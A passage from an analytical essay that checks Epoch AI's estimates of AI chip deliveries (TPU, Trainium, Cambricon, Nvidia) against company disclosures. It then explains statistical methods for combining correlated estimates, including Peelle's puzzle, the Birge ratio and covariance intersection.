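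A revised estimate is weaker evidence than a company disclosure because it could also be wrong. Comments from Broadcom have since provided a partial test of Epoch AI's margin estimate. On the company's first earnings call of fiscal 2026, according to Epoch, chief executive Hock Tan rejected a suggestion that margins on custom AI chips were only 45–50%. Epoch takes his comments to imply about 60–65%, the upper part of the 50–65% range it had set in January. If the true margin was 62.5%, TPUs cost 13% more than at the middle of Epoch's range, and the same revenue would correspond to 12% fewer TPUs.

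Prices for the v7, the newest generation in Epoch's model, are less certain. Epoch's median is $12,000, close to two outside reports of $12,000 and $13,000, but a research firm that agreed with Epoch on three older TPUs estimated $8,000 for the v7. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch's median.

### Cambricon

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, is unusual in publishing unit counts. In its 2025 annual report, it disclosed that it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436, with production up 409.84% from 2024. That growth rate implies that it produced 25,042 chips in 2024 (127,673 / 5.0984). Outside analysts had estimated 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip, at 25,000 to 26,000.

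Cambricon's figures cover all its products, which makes the match less convincing. Sales grew by 201.57%, which implies that Cambricon sold 38,943 chips in 2024, about 13,900 more than it made. Epoch AI assumes that these extra chips were small, cheap ones for embedded devices and that all 25,042 chips produced were Siyuan 590s. But Cambricon may have sold some chips from stock, and the production figure may include some of the cheap ones. Epoch's numbers also imply that the average price of a Siyuan 590 rose by 26% in 2025, which Epoch attributes to an early discount for ByteDance. If the price had been the same in both years, Cambricon would have sold about 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024.

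For 2025, Epoch subtracts about 7,200 lower-priced chips from Cambricon's total sales and gets 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Because this estimate is based on the company's annual report, the report can't be used to check it, but it can be used to check the revenue method. Press reports in September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan per chip. Dividing Cambricon's data center chip revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by those prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips. The count based on the annual report is slightly above that range, probably because large customers paid less than the market price.

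Good agreement between the Cambricon estimate and the company's annual report adds little confidence in the world total, because Cambricon's 2025 sales amount to only about 29,000 H100e, or 0.1% of the world stock. That figure assumes 0.26 H100e per chip, a conversion rate that is also uncertain and cannot be checked against the annual report.

### Disclosures in 2026

Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2026 allow a second check on the Trainium estimates. Converge Digest reports that Amazon deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the past year and that more than half were Trainium. Epoch's revised figures imply about 875,000 Trainium2 deliveries in the last three quarters of 2025. If deliveries continued at the pace of late 2025, the twelve-month total would be 1.2 million, or 57% of Amazon's figure. The old estimate, likewise extended, would give 2.15 million, which would account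 for Amazon's entire figure without any Nvidia chips. The revised figures came before these results but depend on Amazon's February statement, so the agreement mostly shows that Amazon was consistent and that Epoch's timing of deliveries is plausible.

In October 2026, Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (鲍 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That is roughly 570,000 per quarter, compared with an average of about 525,000 in the year to March. If Jassy rounded to the nearest second, the true number is between 550,000 and 590,000. The statement covers all makes of chip, so it can be used to check an estimate of Amazon's total purchases but not one of Trainium alone.

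Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, and its new Rubin generation brought in $20 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Analysts who had assumed a share for Rubin beforehand can now check it against a figure of about 19% of data center revenue. These disclosures are in dollars, so the number of chips is still uncertain. At an illustrative price of $50,000 per chip, $20 billion would correspond to 400,000 Rubin chips, and at $70,000 it would correspond to about 286,000. If Nvidia later publishes a unit count, analysts will again have to divide it by two, because the company's slide applied the same counting rule to Rubin.

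Readers cannot check an estimate of delivered chips against company plans or sales forecasts. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin through 2027. Haranas' *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, announced plans for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. Readers can check both predictions once the periods they cover have ended.

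Garman also said that Amazon had built "the world's largest fleet" of Nvidia GPUs. This seems to conflict with Epoch's estimates that Microsoft received 21% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and Amazon 9%. But Garman was speaking at a promotional event and didn't define the fleet, which could include many older or weaker GPUs, so his claim is a poor reason to change the ownership estimates.

Company disclosures can also contain errors. Auditors check revenue in annual accounts, but they do not necessarily check a number on a keynote slide. Even an honest company may round or choose a flattering definition, and figures from a party with a motive to mislead are harder still to rely on. Companies also choose which numbers to publish, so the Epoch entries that can be checked against disclosures are not a random sample. Amazon announced its total for Trainium2, which was fully subscribed, but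 Epoch has found no comparable figure for the older Trainium and Inferentia chips. Estimates of their 2024 volume range from about 200,000 to 1 million.

### Scoring intervals when misses share a cause

The coverage of a set of intervals is the fraction that contain the true value. For 90% intervals, it should be close to 90% in the long run. There are too few cases above to measure coverage. Trainium2 is the only clear case in which Epoch published an estimate before a company total, and that estimate had no interval.

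Epoch's January table has eight quarterly entries for Trainium2, but they count as only one test because Epoch divided a single total among the quarters. Its revised figures are 40% to 47% lower, so if each entry had a 90% interval with a factor of 1.5, all eight would have missed. If the intervals were correctly sized and the errors independent, the chance of that would be one in 100 million. Because the entries share one error, the chance is 10%.

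Most cases are between these extremes. The table shows what happens to ten correctly sized 90% intervals if the errors are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that a second interval misses if the first does | Chance of no misses in ten | Chance of three or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
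| 1 | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The shared price produces a correlation of about 0.6 between estimates of Hopper sales in different quarters of 2024. This makes both clusters of misses and perfect records more common than they would be if the errors were independent. Three misses in ten are therefore weaker evidence that the intervals are too narrow, and ten hits are weaker evidence that they are wide enough.

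The simplest remedy is to group entries by the input most likely to have caused the error and to score each group once. An analyst who can estimate the correlations can instead score several errors jointly. For two errors, let *z₁* and *z₂* be the errors divided by their standard deviations and *r* their correlation. Then

*D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)*

measures how surprising the pair is. If the errors are normal, the chance of a value at least as large as *D²* is *e* to the power of *−D²/2*.

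Suppose Epoch's totals for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips each have a standard deviation of 8%, which is between the values for independent and fully shared quarterly errors. Nvidia's rounding adds about 7% for Hopper and 5% for Blackwell. If the rounding is independent of Epoch's errors, the combined standard deviations are 10.8% and 9.3%, so Epoch's errors of +7.5% and -15% are 0.7 and -1.6 standard deviations. The chance of two errors at least this surprising is 20% if Epoch's errors are independent of each other. If they have a correlation of 0.5 because the same source influenced both prices, the chance falls to 11%, since such errors should usually have the same sign. If they have a correlation of -0.5 because Epoch divided one revenue figure between the generations, it rises to 26%. None of these probabilities is low enough to show that Epoch's intervals are too narrow, but the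 test is lenient because Epoch knew Nvidia's figures in advance.

The Nvidia and TPU errors may have a common cause. In both cases Epoch seems to have given too much weight to an older generation, which lowered its estimate of computing power more than its estimate of units. If Epoch tends to underestimate how quickly new chips replace old ones, the two errors are evidence of a single flaw in its method, and its estimates could again be too low while Rubin replaces Blackwell. The evidence for this tendency is thin, since high Blackwell prices could explain much of the Nvidia gap. The Trainium2 error was in the opposite direction and had a different cause.

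## Combining estimates whose correlation can be estimated

An analyst who has several estimates of the same chip stock usually wants to combine them into one figure with one interval. The standard method is the inverse-variance average, which weights each estimate by one over its variance:

*weight of an estimate = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ variance over all estimates)*

*variance of the average = 1 ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ variance over all estimates)*

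Suppose analyst A counts 2.5 million chips with a half-width of 0.25 million, and analyst B counts 3.0 million with a half-width of 0.5 million. A's variance is a quarter of B's, so A gets a weight of 80% and B gets 20%. The weighted average is 2.6 million with a half-width of 0.22 million, which is smaller than either analyst's.

The method assumes that both analysts count the same thing, that neither is biased, that they state their errors correctly, and that those errors are independent. An overconfident analyst gets too much weight. If the errors are correlated, both the weights and the interval are wrong.

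### The effective number of sources

Take *n* estimates of one quantity that all have standard deviation *s*, with the same correlation *r* between each pair. The rule for a total of equal, correlated estimates also applies to their mean. Written as a variance, it is

*variance of mean = s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n*

If *k* estimates were independent, the variance of their mean would be *s²/k*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of independent estimates that would be equally precise:

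*effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]*

For positive *r*, this number rises toward 1/*r* as *n* grows but never exceeds it. The table shows the half-width of the mean when each estimate has a half-width of 20%.

| Number of estimates | Half-width if independent | Half-width if *r* = 0.6 | Effective number if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 17.9% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 11.5% | 17.1% | 1.36 |
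| 10 | 6.3% | 16.0% | 1.56 |
| No limit | 0% | 15.5% | 1.67 |

A fourth estimate of the same kind would lower the half-width only from 17.1% to 16.7%. An independent fourth estimate with a half-width of 30% would lower it to 14.9%, which is lower than any number of further correlated estimates could bring it. A rough count based on the power use of data centers could therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another careful count based on Nvidia's revenue.

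Decision theorists have worked out how to combine dependent expert opinions. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model for combining experts' probability distributions and found that the result is quite sensitive to the dependence between experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is equivalent to, and called the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, gave similar equivalents for experts who state probabilities, though in some cases only as upper and lower bounds.

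Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects measured correlations between experts, which range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. When 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast the number of pages it would sell, the average correlation was 0.60. By the formula, the 13 forecasters would be worth only 1.6 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because forecasts also move together when all the experts correctly follow real changes. The formula requires the correlation between their errors, which can be lower.

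### Weights for two correlated estimates

When two estimates differ in precision, the analyst can choose weights that make the variance of the combination as small as possible. If *s₁* is the smaller standard deviation and *s₂* the larger, the weights are

*weight of less precise estimate = (s₁² − r s₁s₂) ÷ (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)*

*weight of more precise estimate = 1 − weight of less precise estimate*

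Statisticians call the result the best linear unbiased estimate. With *r* = 0 it is the ordinary inverse-variance average. For A's 2.5 million and B's 3.0 million, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Weight of B | Combined estimate | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.60 million | 0.22 million |
| 0.3 | 11% | 2.55 million | 0.24 million |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2.50 million | 0.25 million |
| 0.7 | -18% | 2.41 million | 0.24 million |
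| 0.9 | -57% | 2.21 million | 0.18 million |

The weight on the less precise count is negative when *r* is greater than *s₁/s₂*, which is 0.5 here. The combined estimate is then below both counts, the lower of which is 2.5 million chips.

A combined estimate outside the range of the two individual estimates can be reasonable if a shared error affects one more strongly than the other. Suppose analysts A and B use the same figure for TSMC's packaging capacity to estimate the number of Nvidia chips. A's count is proportional to capacity, while B subtracts a fixed number of wafers for other customers, about half the total, and assigns the rest to Nvidia. If the capacity figure is 10% too high, A's count is 10% too high and B's is about 20% too high. When B's count is above A's, the most likely reason is that the capacity figure is too high, so the true number is probably below both.

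A shared error that changes both estimates by the same amount cannot produce a negative weight. The covariance of the estimates then equals the variance of the shared error, which is at most *s₁²*, so *r* is at most *s₁/s₂*. *Defense of the Least Squares Solution to Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* (2011) proves this. An analyst who gets a negative weight should therefore be able to explain why the shared input affects one estimate more than the other.

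The true value often lies outside the range of two estimates. *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (Nisius, 2014) simulated five million pairs of unbiased estimates with standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.15. The true value lay between the two estimates in half of the pairs when the estimates were independent, but in only about 14% when their correlation was 0.9.

When estimates are strongly correlated, the combined result depends on a correlation that nobody knows precisely. Raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 in the table lowers the combined estimate by 200,000 chips and narrows its interval by a quarter. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) warns that combining highly correlated values may not be sensible for this reason. Nisius suggests checking how much adding the second estimate improves on the better one alone. For correlations between 0.3 and 0.7,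 B narrows A's interval by less than 4%, so an analyst would lose almost nothing by using A's count alone.

### Peelle's pertinent puzzle

In 1987, R. W. Peelle of Oak Ridge National Laboratory described a case in which this method gives a strange result. Two measurements of the same quantity are 1.5 and 1.0. Each has an independent error of 10% and both share an error of 20%. (In this example, the errors and the ± values are standard deviations.) The usual calculation takes these percentages of each measured value:

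- variance of the first measurement: 0.15² + 0.30² = 0.1125
- variance of the second measurement: 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05
- covariance: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

The weight of the first measurement is (0.05 − 0.06) ÷ (0.05 + 0.1125 − 0.12) = −0.24, and the weight of the second is 1.24. The combined value is 0.88 ± 0.22, which is below both measurements.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the shared error changes the first measurement by 0.30 whenever it changes the second by 0.20. Both measurements are of the same quantity, so a shared error of 20% changes both by the same amount, 20% of the true value. Under the wrong assumption, a large shared error seems to explain part of the gap between the measurements, and correcting for it lowers both. The whole gap must actually come from the independent errors.

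Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, gives a formula for the resulting bias:

*result = average based on independent errors ÷ (1 + u²H)*

Here *u* is the shared relative error, and *H* is the squared difference between the measurements divided by the sum of their independent variances. In Peelle's example, the average based on independent errors is 1.154 and *H* is 0.25 ÷ 0.0325 = 7.7. With *u* = 0.2, the result is 1.154 ÷ 1.31 = 0.88.

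The bias gets worse as the analyst adds estimates, even if they are consistent with one another. According to *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, a set of lecture notes, the average correction factor for *n* consistent measurements is 1 ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*u²*]. With a shared error (*u*) of 20%, ten measurements would give a result about 26% too low. *Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle and its Solution* (2012) shows that the combined value tends to zero as the number of measurements increases.

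The standard fix is to calculate the shared error from one common value, such as the combined estimate, instead of from each measurement. Equivalently, the analyst can average the measurements using only their independent errors and add the shared error at the end. This gives 1.15 ± 0.25. The average is still closer to 1.0 than to 1.5 because each independent error is 10% of its measurement, so the smaller measurement has a smaller error and gets more weight. If the independent errors are also percentages of the true value, the two measurements should get equal weight. Nisius gets 1.25 ± 0.27 this way, and averaging the logarithms gives 1.22.

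The original answer is correct in some situations. *Probabilistic interpretation of Peelle's pertinent puzzle and its resolution* (Hanson, Kawano and Talou, 2004) describes an experiment in which a background signal grows steadily and is 1.5 times as large during the first measurement as during the second. An error in the growth rate then changes the first result by 0.30 when it changes the second by 0.20, so 0.88 is the right estimate. An analyst can't tell from the percentages alone which situation applies.

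Suppose two analysts estimate how many H100s Nvidia sold in a year. The first puts H100 revenue at $42.3 billion and the second at $28.2 billion, each with an independent error of 10%. Both divide by the same assumed price of $28,200, which has an error of 20%, and get counts of 1.5 million and 1.0 million. A reader who sees only these counts and percentages might do Peelle's calculation and get 0.88 million chips. But a wrong price changes both counts by the same percentage, so it can't explain why one is 50% higher. The reader should instead take the geometric mean of the revenues, $34.5 billion, and divide it by the price once, which gives 1.22 million chips.

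But the large difference between the two revenue figures should be explained before they are averaged. With independent errors of 10%, a ratio of 1.5 is 2.9 standard deviations from 1, and a gap that large or larger would occur by chance about once in 250 cases. At least one analyst has probably understated the error or included other products. *Recommendations and Case Studies on Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* (Cooper-Troendle, 2026) makes the same point about thermometer readings of 90 and 100, which combine to 83 because their independent errors are supposed to be only 2%. The problem still arises in neutrino research, where *Improving Neutrino-Nuclei Interaction Models* (Abe, Aliaga-Soplin and colleagues, 2025) treats an unexpectedly low combined result as a warning that the data and the model disagree.

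### Ways to estimate the correlation

The most reliable method is to model the shared input explicitly. If two counts use the same price, the share of their variance that comes from the price gives the correlation, as it did for the quarterly Hopper counts. This works only for inputs the analyst knows about, and it requires access to the calculations, so it can't be used on a chip count that a bank publishes without its method.

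When many estimates share several sources, the analyst can build a common-factor model from a table of root sources. Each estimate's error is a sum of errors from the shared sources, multiplied by how strongly the estimate responds to each, plus an error of its own. The covariance of two estimates is

*covariance = sum over shared sources of (effect on first estimate × effect on second estimate)*

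where each effect is the change caused by an error of one standard deviation in that source. The sources' errors have to be independent of one another. The table gives an invented example with three chip counts, two based on revenue and one on packaging. It shows how much each source contributes to the half-width.

| Estimate | Price reports | Mix of chip types | Own error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
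| Revenue, first analyst | 12% | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Revenue, second analyst | 12% | 6% | 14.8% | 20% |
| Packaging | 0% | 16% | 12% | 20% |

The correlation between the two revenue counts is (12 × 12 + 10 × 6) ÷ (20 × 20) = 0.51. The packaging count has a correlation of 0.40 with the first revenue count and 0.24 with the second. The mean of all three has a half-width of 15.3%, the same as averaging 1.7 independent sources would give.

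The entries in such a table are mostly judgment. Any source the analyst overlooks counts as zero, so the model tends to understate the correlation. Treating a research firm as a single source can overstate it, because the firm may be wrong about prices but right about delivery dates.

Broomell and Budescu analyze a similar model in which experts take weighted averages of the same information. Suppose two analysts use the same two price reports, whose errors are independent and equally large. One gives two thirds of the weight to the first report, and the other gives two thirds to the second. The errors of their price estimates still have a correlation of 0.8, so weighting the reports differently does little to make the estimates independent.

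A third approach is to measure how past errors moved together. Weather forecasters can do this with thousands of forecasts, but chip analysts have very few cases in which several of them published estimates before a company disclosed the actual number. If five such cases showed a correlation of 0.6, the 90% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.4 to 0.95. Even with 30 cases, it would run from 0.36 to 0.77. The correlation may also change when analysts change their sources or when a company starts to publish more.

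The remaining option is to ask experts. In the experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), people's direct judgments of a correlation varied less than correlations derived from other kinds of questions. Training and experience with the variables helped somewhat. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* finds that averaging several experts' judgments improves accuracy much more than asking one expert in several ways. For chip estimates, however, the experts could all be unaware of the same hidden source. Asking separately about each cause of error, as Nisius recommends for physics, at least makes their reasoning visible.

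A rough value of *r* is often good enough for a simple average. For three estimates with half-widths of 20%, changing *r* from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the half-width of the mean only from 15.5% to 18.6%. The optimal weights for unequal estimates can be much more sensitive to *r*, so an analyst who is unsure of its value has good reason to use simpler weights.

When the analyst can name the input that estimates share, modeling it explicitly is better than assigning a correlation. The model then gives the right correlation both for totals, where errors in the shared input add up, and for ratios, where they cancel. This also prevents Peelle's mistake, because the shared input, such as a price, enters the calculation only once.

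Knowing the source of the correlation also shows how much new information would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the correlation of 0.6 among three counts comes entirely from a shared price, and Nvidia then publishes the true average price. The remaining errors are independent, so the half-width of the mean falls from 17.1% to 7.3%. An analyst who knew only that *r* was 0.6 could not make this update. Adding more counts that used the old price could not have brought the half-width below 15.5%.

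### Estimates that agree too closely

The physicist Raymond Birge proposed a test in 1932 of whether measurements scatter as much as their stated errors imply. For *n* estimates,

*R² = [sum of (estimate − weighted mean)² ÷ variance] ÷ (n − 1)*

The Birge ratio is *R*, though some authors use the name for *R²*. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) explains that *R²* should be close to 1 if the stated errors are right, and that its distribution is known if the errors are normal, so an analyst can test it. A ratio well above 1 means that the estimates differ more than their stated errors imply. A common response, described in *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* (2019), is to enlarge the errors until *R²* equals 1.

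A ratio *R* well below 1 means that the estimates agree more closely than expected from their stated errors. Correlation is one possible cause, because shared errors add nothing to the scatter. For equally precise estimates with correlation *r*, the expected value of *R²* is 1 − *r*, or 0.4 when *r* = 0.6.

The analysts may instead have overstated their errors, which would have the opposite effect on the combined uncertainty. *Isospin-symmetry violation* (2026) discusses measurements of subatomic particles called kaons that differ from a theoretical prediction by 5.3 standard deviations, with *R²* = 0.57. The true discrepancy is about 7 standard deviations if the experimenters overstated their errors, but only about 3 if the errors within each experiment are fully correlated. The scatter reflects only the size of the independent errors, so it can't show which explanation is right.

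Analysts can also produce close agreement by checking their work against a published figure. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) examined 31 measurements of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighboring galaxy, published after a major Hubble Space Telescope project had announced its value. They clustered around that value much more tightly than their stated errors implied, while earlier measurements had scattered more widely than theirs implied. The paper attributes the clustering to a bandwagon effect and considers overstated errors an unlikely explanation. Something similar could happen with chip estimates if analysts recheck their counts only when they differ from everyone else's. Selectively publishing counts that agree would have the same effect.

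With few estimates, close agreement can also be luck. For three independent estimates with correct normal errors, *R²* falls below a value *a* with probability 1 − *e*^(−*a*), so it is below 0.1 in 10% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 22%, so such a low value is only weak evidence of correlation. *Bayesian and Monte Carlo approaches to estimating uncertainty* (2025) criticizes adjusting errors until *R²* is exactly 1, because many other values are also plausible. Even with 15 consistent estimates of one quantity, *R²* would fall between 0.47 and 1.69 in 90% of cases.

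If the analyst has an estimate of the correlation, the test can include it. Kacker, Forbes and colleagues (2008) generalized the test to correlated results in *Classical and Bayesian Interpretation of the Birge Test of Consistency*. For equally precise estimates with the same correlation between each pair, their version amounts to dividing *R²* by 1 − *r*.

For Huawei's 910B output in 2024, *R²* depends heavily on which estimates an analyst includes. Three of them are 400,000, 450,000 and 450,000 chips. If each had Epoch's typical uncertainty of a factor of 1.5, *R²* would be 0.08, and three independent estimates would agree this closely only 7% of the time. Shared sources could explain the agreement, but so could rounding or smaller errors than assumed. Adding the *Financial Times* figure of 200,000 raises *R²* to 2.5, which suggests that the estimates disagree more than the assumed uncertainty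 would predict. The newspaper's figure may have a narrower scope, so the analyst needs to establish what each estimate covers before interpreting the ratio.

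## Combining estimates whose correlation is unknown

A bank may publish a chip count with an error range but no method, and a research firm may sell another count while keeping its sources confidential. An analyst needs the correlation between the two counts' errors to calculate the optimal weights for combining them, but can't calculate that correlation from what the bank and the firm disclose.

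Assuming independence makes the interval too narrow if the counts share a source, but guessing a high correlation can also make it too narrow. Analysts A and B counted 2.5 million and 3.0 million chips, and the optimal weights for a correlation of 0.9 gave a half-width of only 0.18 million. If their errors are actually independent, the half-width with those weights is 0.49 million, almost three times the stated one. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (Bochardt and Uhlmann, 2010) points out that an analyst can overstate a variance to be safe, but there is no equally safe way to approximate a correlation.

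### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a rule for combining estimates that never understates the error, whatever the correlation, as long as the original estimates don't understate theirs. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published it in 1997, and engineers use it mainly in networks of sensors, robots and vehicles that exchange estimates. For two estimates *x₁* and *x₂* of one quantity, with variances *V₁* and *V₂*, the rule is

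*1 ÷ V = ω ÷ V₁ + (1 − ω) ÷ V₂*

*combined estimate = V × [ω × x₁ ÷ V₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂ ÷ V₂]*

where *V* is the stated variance of the result and *ω* is a number between 0 and 1. For several quantities at once, *V₁* and *V₂* become tables of variances and covariances, and matrix inversion replaces division.

The rule applies the inverse-variance average after dividing the first estimate's variance by *ω* and the second's by 1 − *ω*. Setting *ω* = 1/2 doubles both variances, so the combined estimate is the same as under independence, but its stated variance is twice as large. Setting *ω* = 1 drops the second estimate. The analyst normally chooses the *ω* that gives the smallest uncertainty. With several quantities, the analyst minimizes a summary of the combined covariance matrix, such as its trace (the sum of the variances) or its determinant, which reflects the volume of the region of likely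 values.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. The error of the combined estimate is a sum *a + b*, where *a* is the first estimate's error times its weight and *b* is the second's error times its weight. For any *a* and *b*, and any *ω* between 0 and 1,

*(a + b)² ≤ a² ÷ ω + b² ÷ (1 − ω)*

because the right side minus the left side equals [(1 − *ω*)*a* − *ωb*]² ÷ [*ω*(1 − *ω*)], which can't be negative. Averaged over all possible errors, the left side is the true variance of the combined estimate. The right side contains only the two separate variances, so the correlation no longer matters, and inserting the rule's weights makes it exactly *V*. If the stated variances are larger than the true ones, the inequality still holds. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, give the corresponding proof for several quantities.

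### A single count

For a single number, 1/*V* is a weighted average of 1/*V₁* and 1/*V₂*, so *V* is at least the smaller of the two variances. The rule therefore keeps the more precise estimate and gives the other no weight. For analysts A and B, the result is A's estimate of 2.5 million, with a half-width of 0.25 million. The optimal weights give the same result when the correlation is 0.5, which is the least favorable value for this pair.

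If both estimates are equally precise, covariance intersection gives the same variance for every *ω*. The analyst can average them, but the interval gets no narrower. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) illustrates this with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Assuming independence gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, which is correct if one estimate is a copy of the other.

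Not counting a gain from combining estimates is most useful when the estimates are exchanged repeatedly. Forsling and colleagues simulated two vehicles that tracked a van approaching a junction and kept sending each other their estimates of its position. When the vehicles treated each other's estimates as independent, they counted the same information several times and understated their uncertainty. They then gave too little weight to new measurements, and the estimated track overshot the van's turn. The track did not overshoot when the vehicles used covariance intersection to combine their estimates.

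Chip analysts could make the same mistake. Suppose two analysts have independent counts, each with a half-width of 20%. They exchange counts and both adopt the average, which correctly has a half-width of 14.1%. If they keep exchanging their averages and assuming independence, they will calculate a half-width of 10% after the second exchange and 3.5% after the fifth, although they learned nothing after the first. Covariance intersection would have kept the half-width at 20% throughout, avoiding the four false reductions but also missing the real one from the first exchange.

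### Estimates that are good at different things

Covariance intersection can reduce uncertainty when each estimate is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose analyst A knows more about Nvidia's older Hopper chips, and analyst B knows more about the newer Blackwell chips. A's standard deviations are 100,000 chips for Hopper and 200,000 for Blackwell, and B's are the reverse. In units of 100,000 chips, A's variances are (1, 4) and B's are (4, 1). Suppose also that each analyst's Hopper and Blackwell errors are uncorrelated with each other.

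With *ω* = 1/2, the rule gives 1/*V* = 0.5/1 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 for each generation, so the variance is 1.6. Assuming that A's errors are independent of B's would give 1/*V* = 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25 and a variance of 0.8.

| Method | Hopper variance | Blackwell variance | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B alone | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Covariance intersection | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
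| Assuming independence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Hopper from A, Blackwell from B | 1 | 1 | up to 4 |

The last row takes each generation from the better analyst. This gives a variance of 1 for both, lower than covariance intersection does, but the variance of the total can be higher. A's Hopper error and B's Blackwell error may be fully correlated, in which case their standard deviations add up to 200,000 chips, a variance of 4 for the total. Covariance intersection guarantees at most 3.2, because its bound holds for every sum and difference of the quantities as well as for each one separately.

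*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (Leonardos and Daniilidis, 2016) proposes a less cautious rule that bounds only the sum of the separate variances. In one example, two estimates have variances of (5, 5) and (3, 7). Covariance intersection gives (3.79, 5.79), while the proposed rule gives (3, 5), the smaller of the two original variances for each quantity. For the Hopper and Blackwell counts, it would likewise give (1, 1). These variances are fine for an analyst who reports the two generations separately, but a reader who added the counts and treated their errors as uncorrelated would get a variance of 2 for the total, when it could be 4.

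The best *ω* depends on what the result is for. In the example, *ω* = 1/2 minimizes the uncertainty in the number of chips. For total computing power, errors in the Blackwell count matter more because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, and the best *ω* for A falls to 1/7. The total then has a standard deviation of at most 313,000 H100e, compared with 320,000 for B alone. With *ω* = 1/2, the bound would be 341,000, which is worse than using B alone.

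### Proofs that no rule can do better

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues (2015) proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection is optimal for combining two estimates of the same set of quantities. Any linear rule with a smaller stated error must understate the true error for some possible correlation. They applied this result to ellipsoidal intersection, a competing method that had looked good in simulations but whose stated errors are smaller than the proof allows.

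The proof doesn't extend to three or more estimates. The usual generalization gives each estimate its own weight, with the weights summing to 1. This method never understates the error, but it may overstate it by more than necessary. Reinhardt and colleagues give an example with three estimates in which the bound is a circle of radius 0.69, although a circle of radius 0.58 covers every result that optimal weights could produce. It is unclear whether any practical rule can achieve the smaller circle.

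Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, extended the optimality proof to two estimates that each cover only some of the quantities or combinations of them. This is a common situation with chip data, where one analyst may count only Hoppers and another only the total. The proof has several conditions:

- Both estimates are unbiased, and neither understates its variances or covariances.
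- The combined estimate is a weighted sum of the two and is also unbiased.
- Nothing is known about the correlation between the two estimates' errors.
- The two estimates together determine all the unknown quantities, and neither contains redundant figures.
- The analyst minimizes a measure that always rises when uncertainty increases, such as the trace or the determinant.

If an analyst can get the number of Blackwells only by subtracting the Hopper count (standard deviation 100,000) from the total (standard deviation 200,000), the result has a standard deviation of 224,000 when the errors are independent. If the correlation is unknown, it could be as high as 300,000, the sum of the two, because one count may be too high when the other is too low. Likewise, the uncertainty range for the memory left over after known uses in late 2024 has a half-width of $1.34 billion if the errors are independent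 and $1.86 billion in the worst case.

Trumpf and colleagues also corrected an earlier result about the choice of *ω*. An estimate can get no weight even when it is the better one for some quantity. In their example, the first estimate has variances of (1, 1) for two quantities, and the second has (1.25, 0.1). Minimizing the determinant gives the first estimate no weight, although it is more precise about the first quantity. Minimizing the trace instead would give it a weight *ω* of about 0.45.

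### Rules for partial knowledge

An analyst usually knows something about how two estimates are related. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes the case where nothing is known as largely settled, and the case of partial knowledge as an active area of research. The table shows how much different kinds of knowledge help when two counts each have a half-width of 20%.

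| What the analyst knows | Half-width of the combined count |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the correlation | 20% |
| The correlation is at most 0.8 | 19.0% |
| 40% of each variance is independent | 17.9% |
| The errors are independent | 14.1% |

The third row uses split covariance intersection. As *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes it, the method divides each error into a part whose correlation with the other estimate is unknown and a part that is independent of everything else. It enlarges only the first part. If *U₁* and *U₂* are the variances of the unknown parts and *I₁* and *I₂* those of the independent parts,

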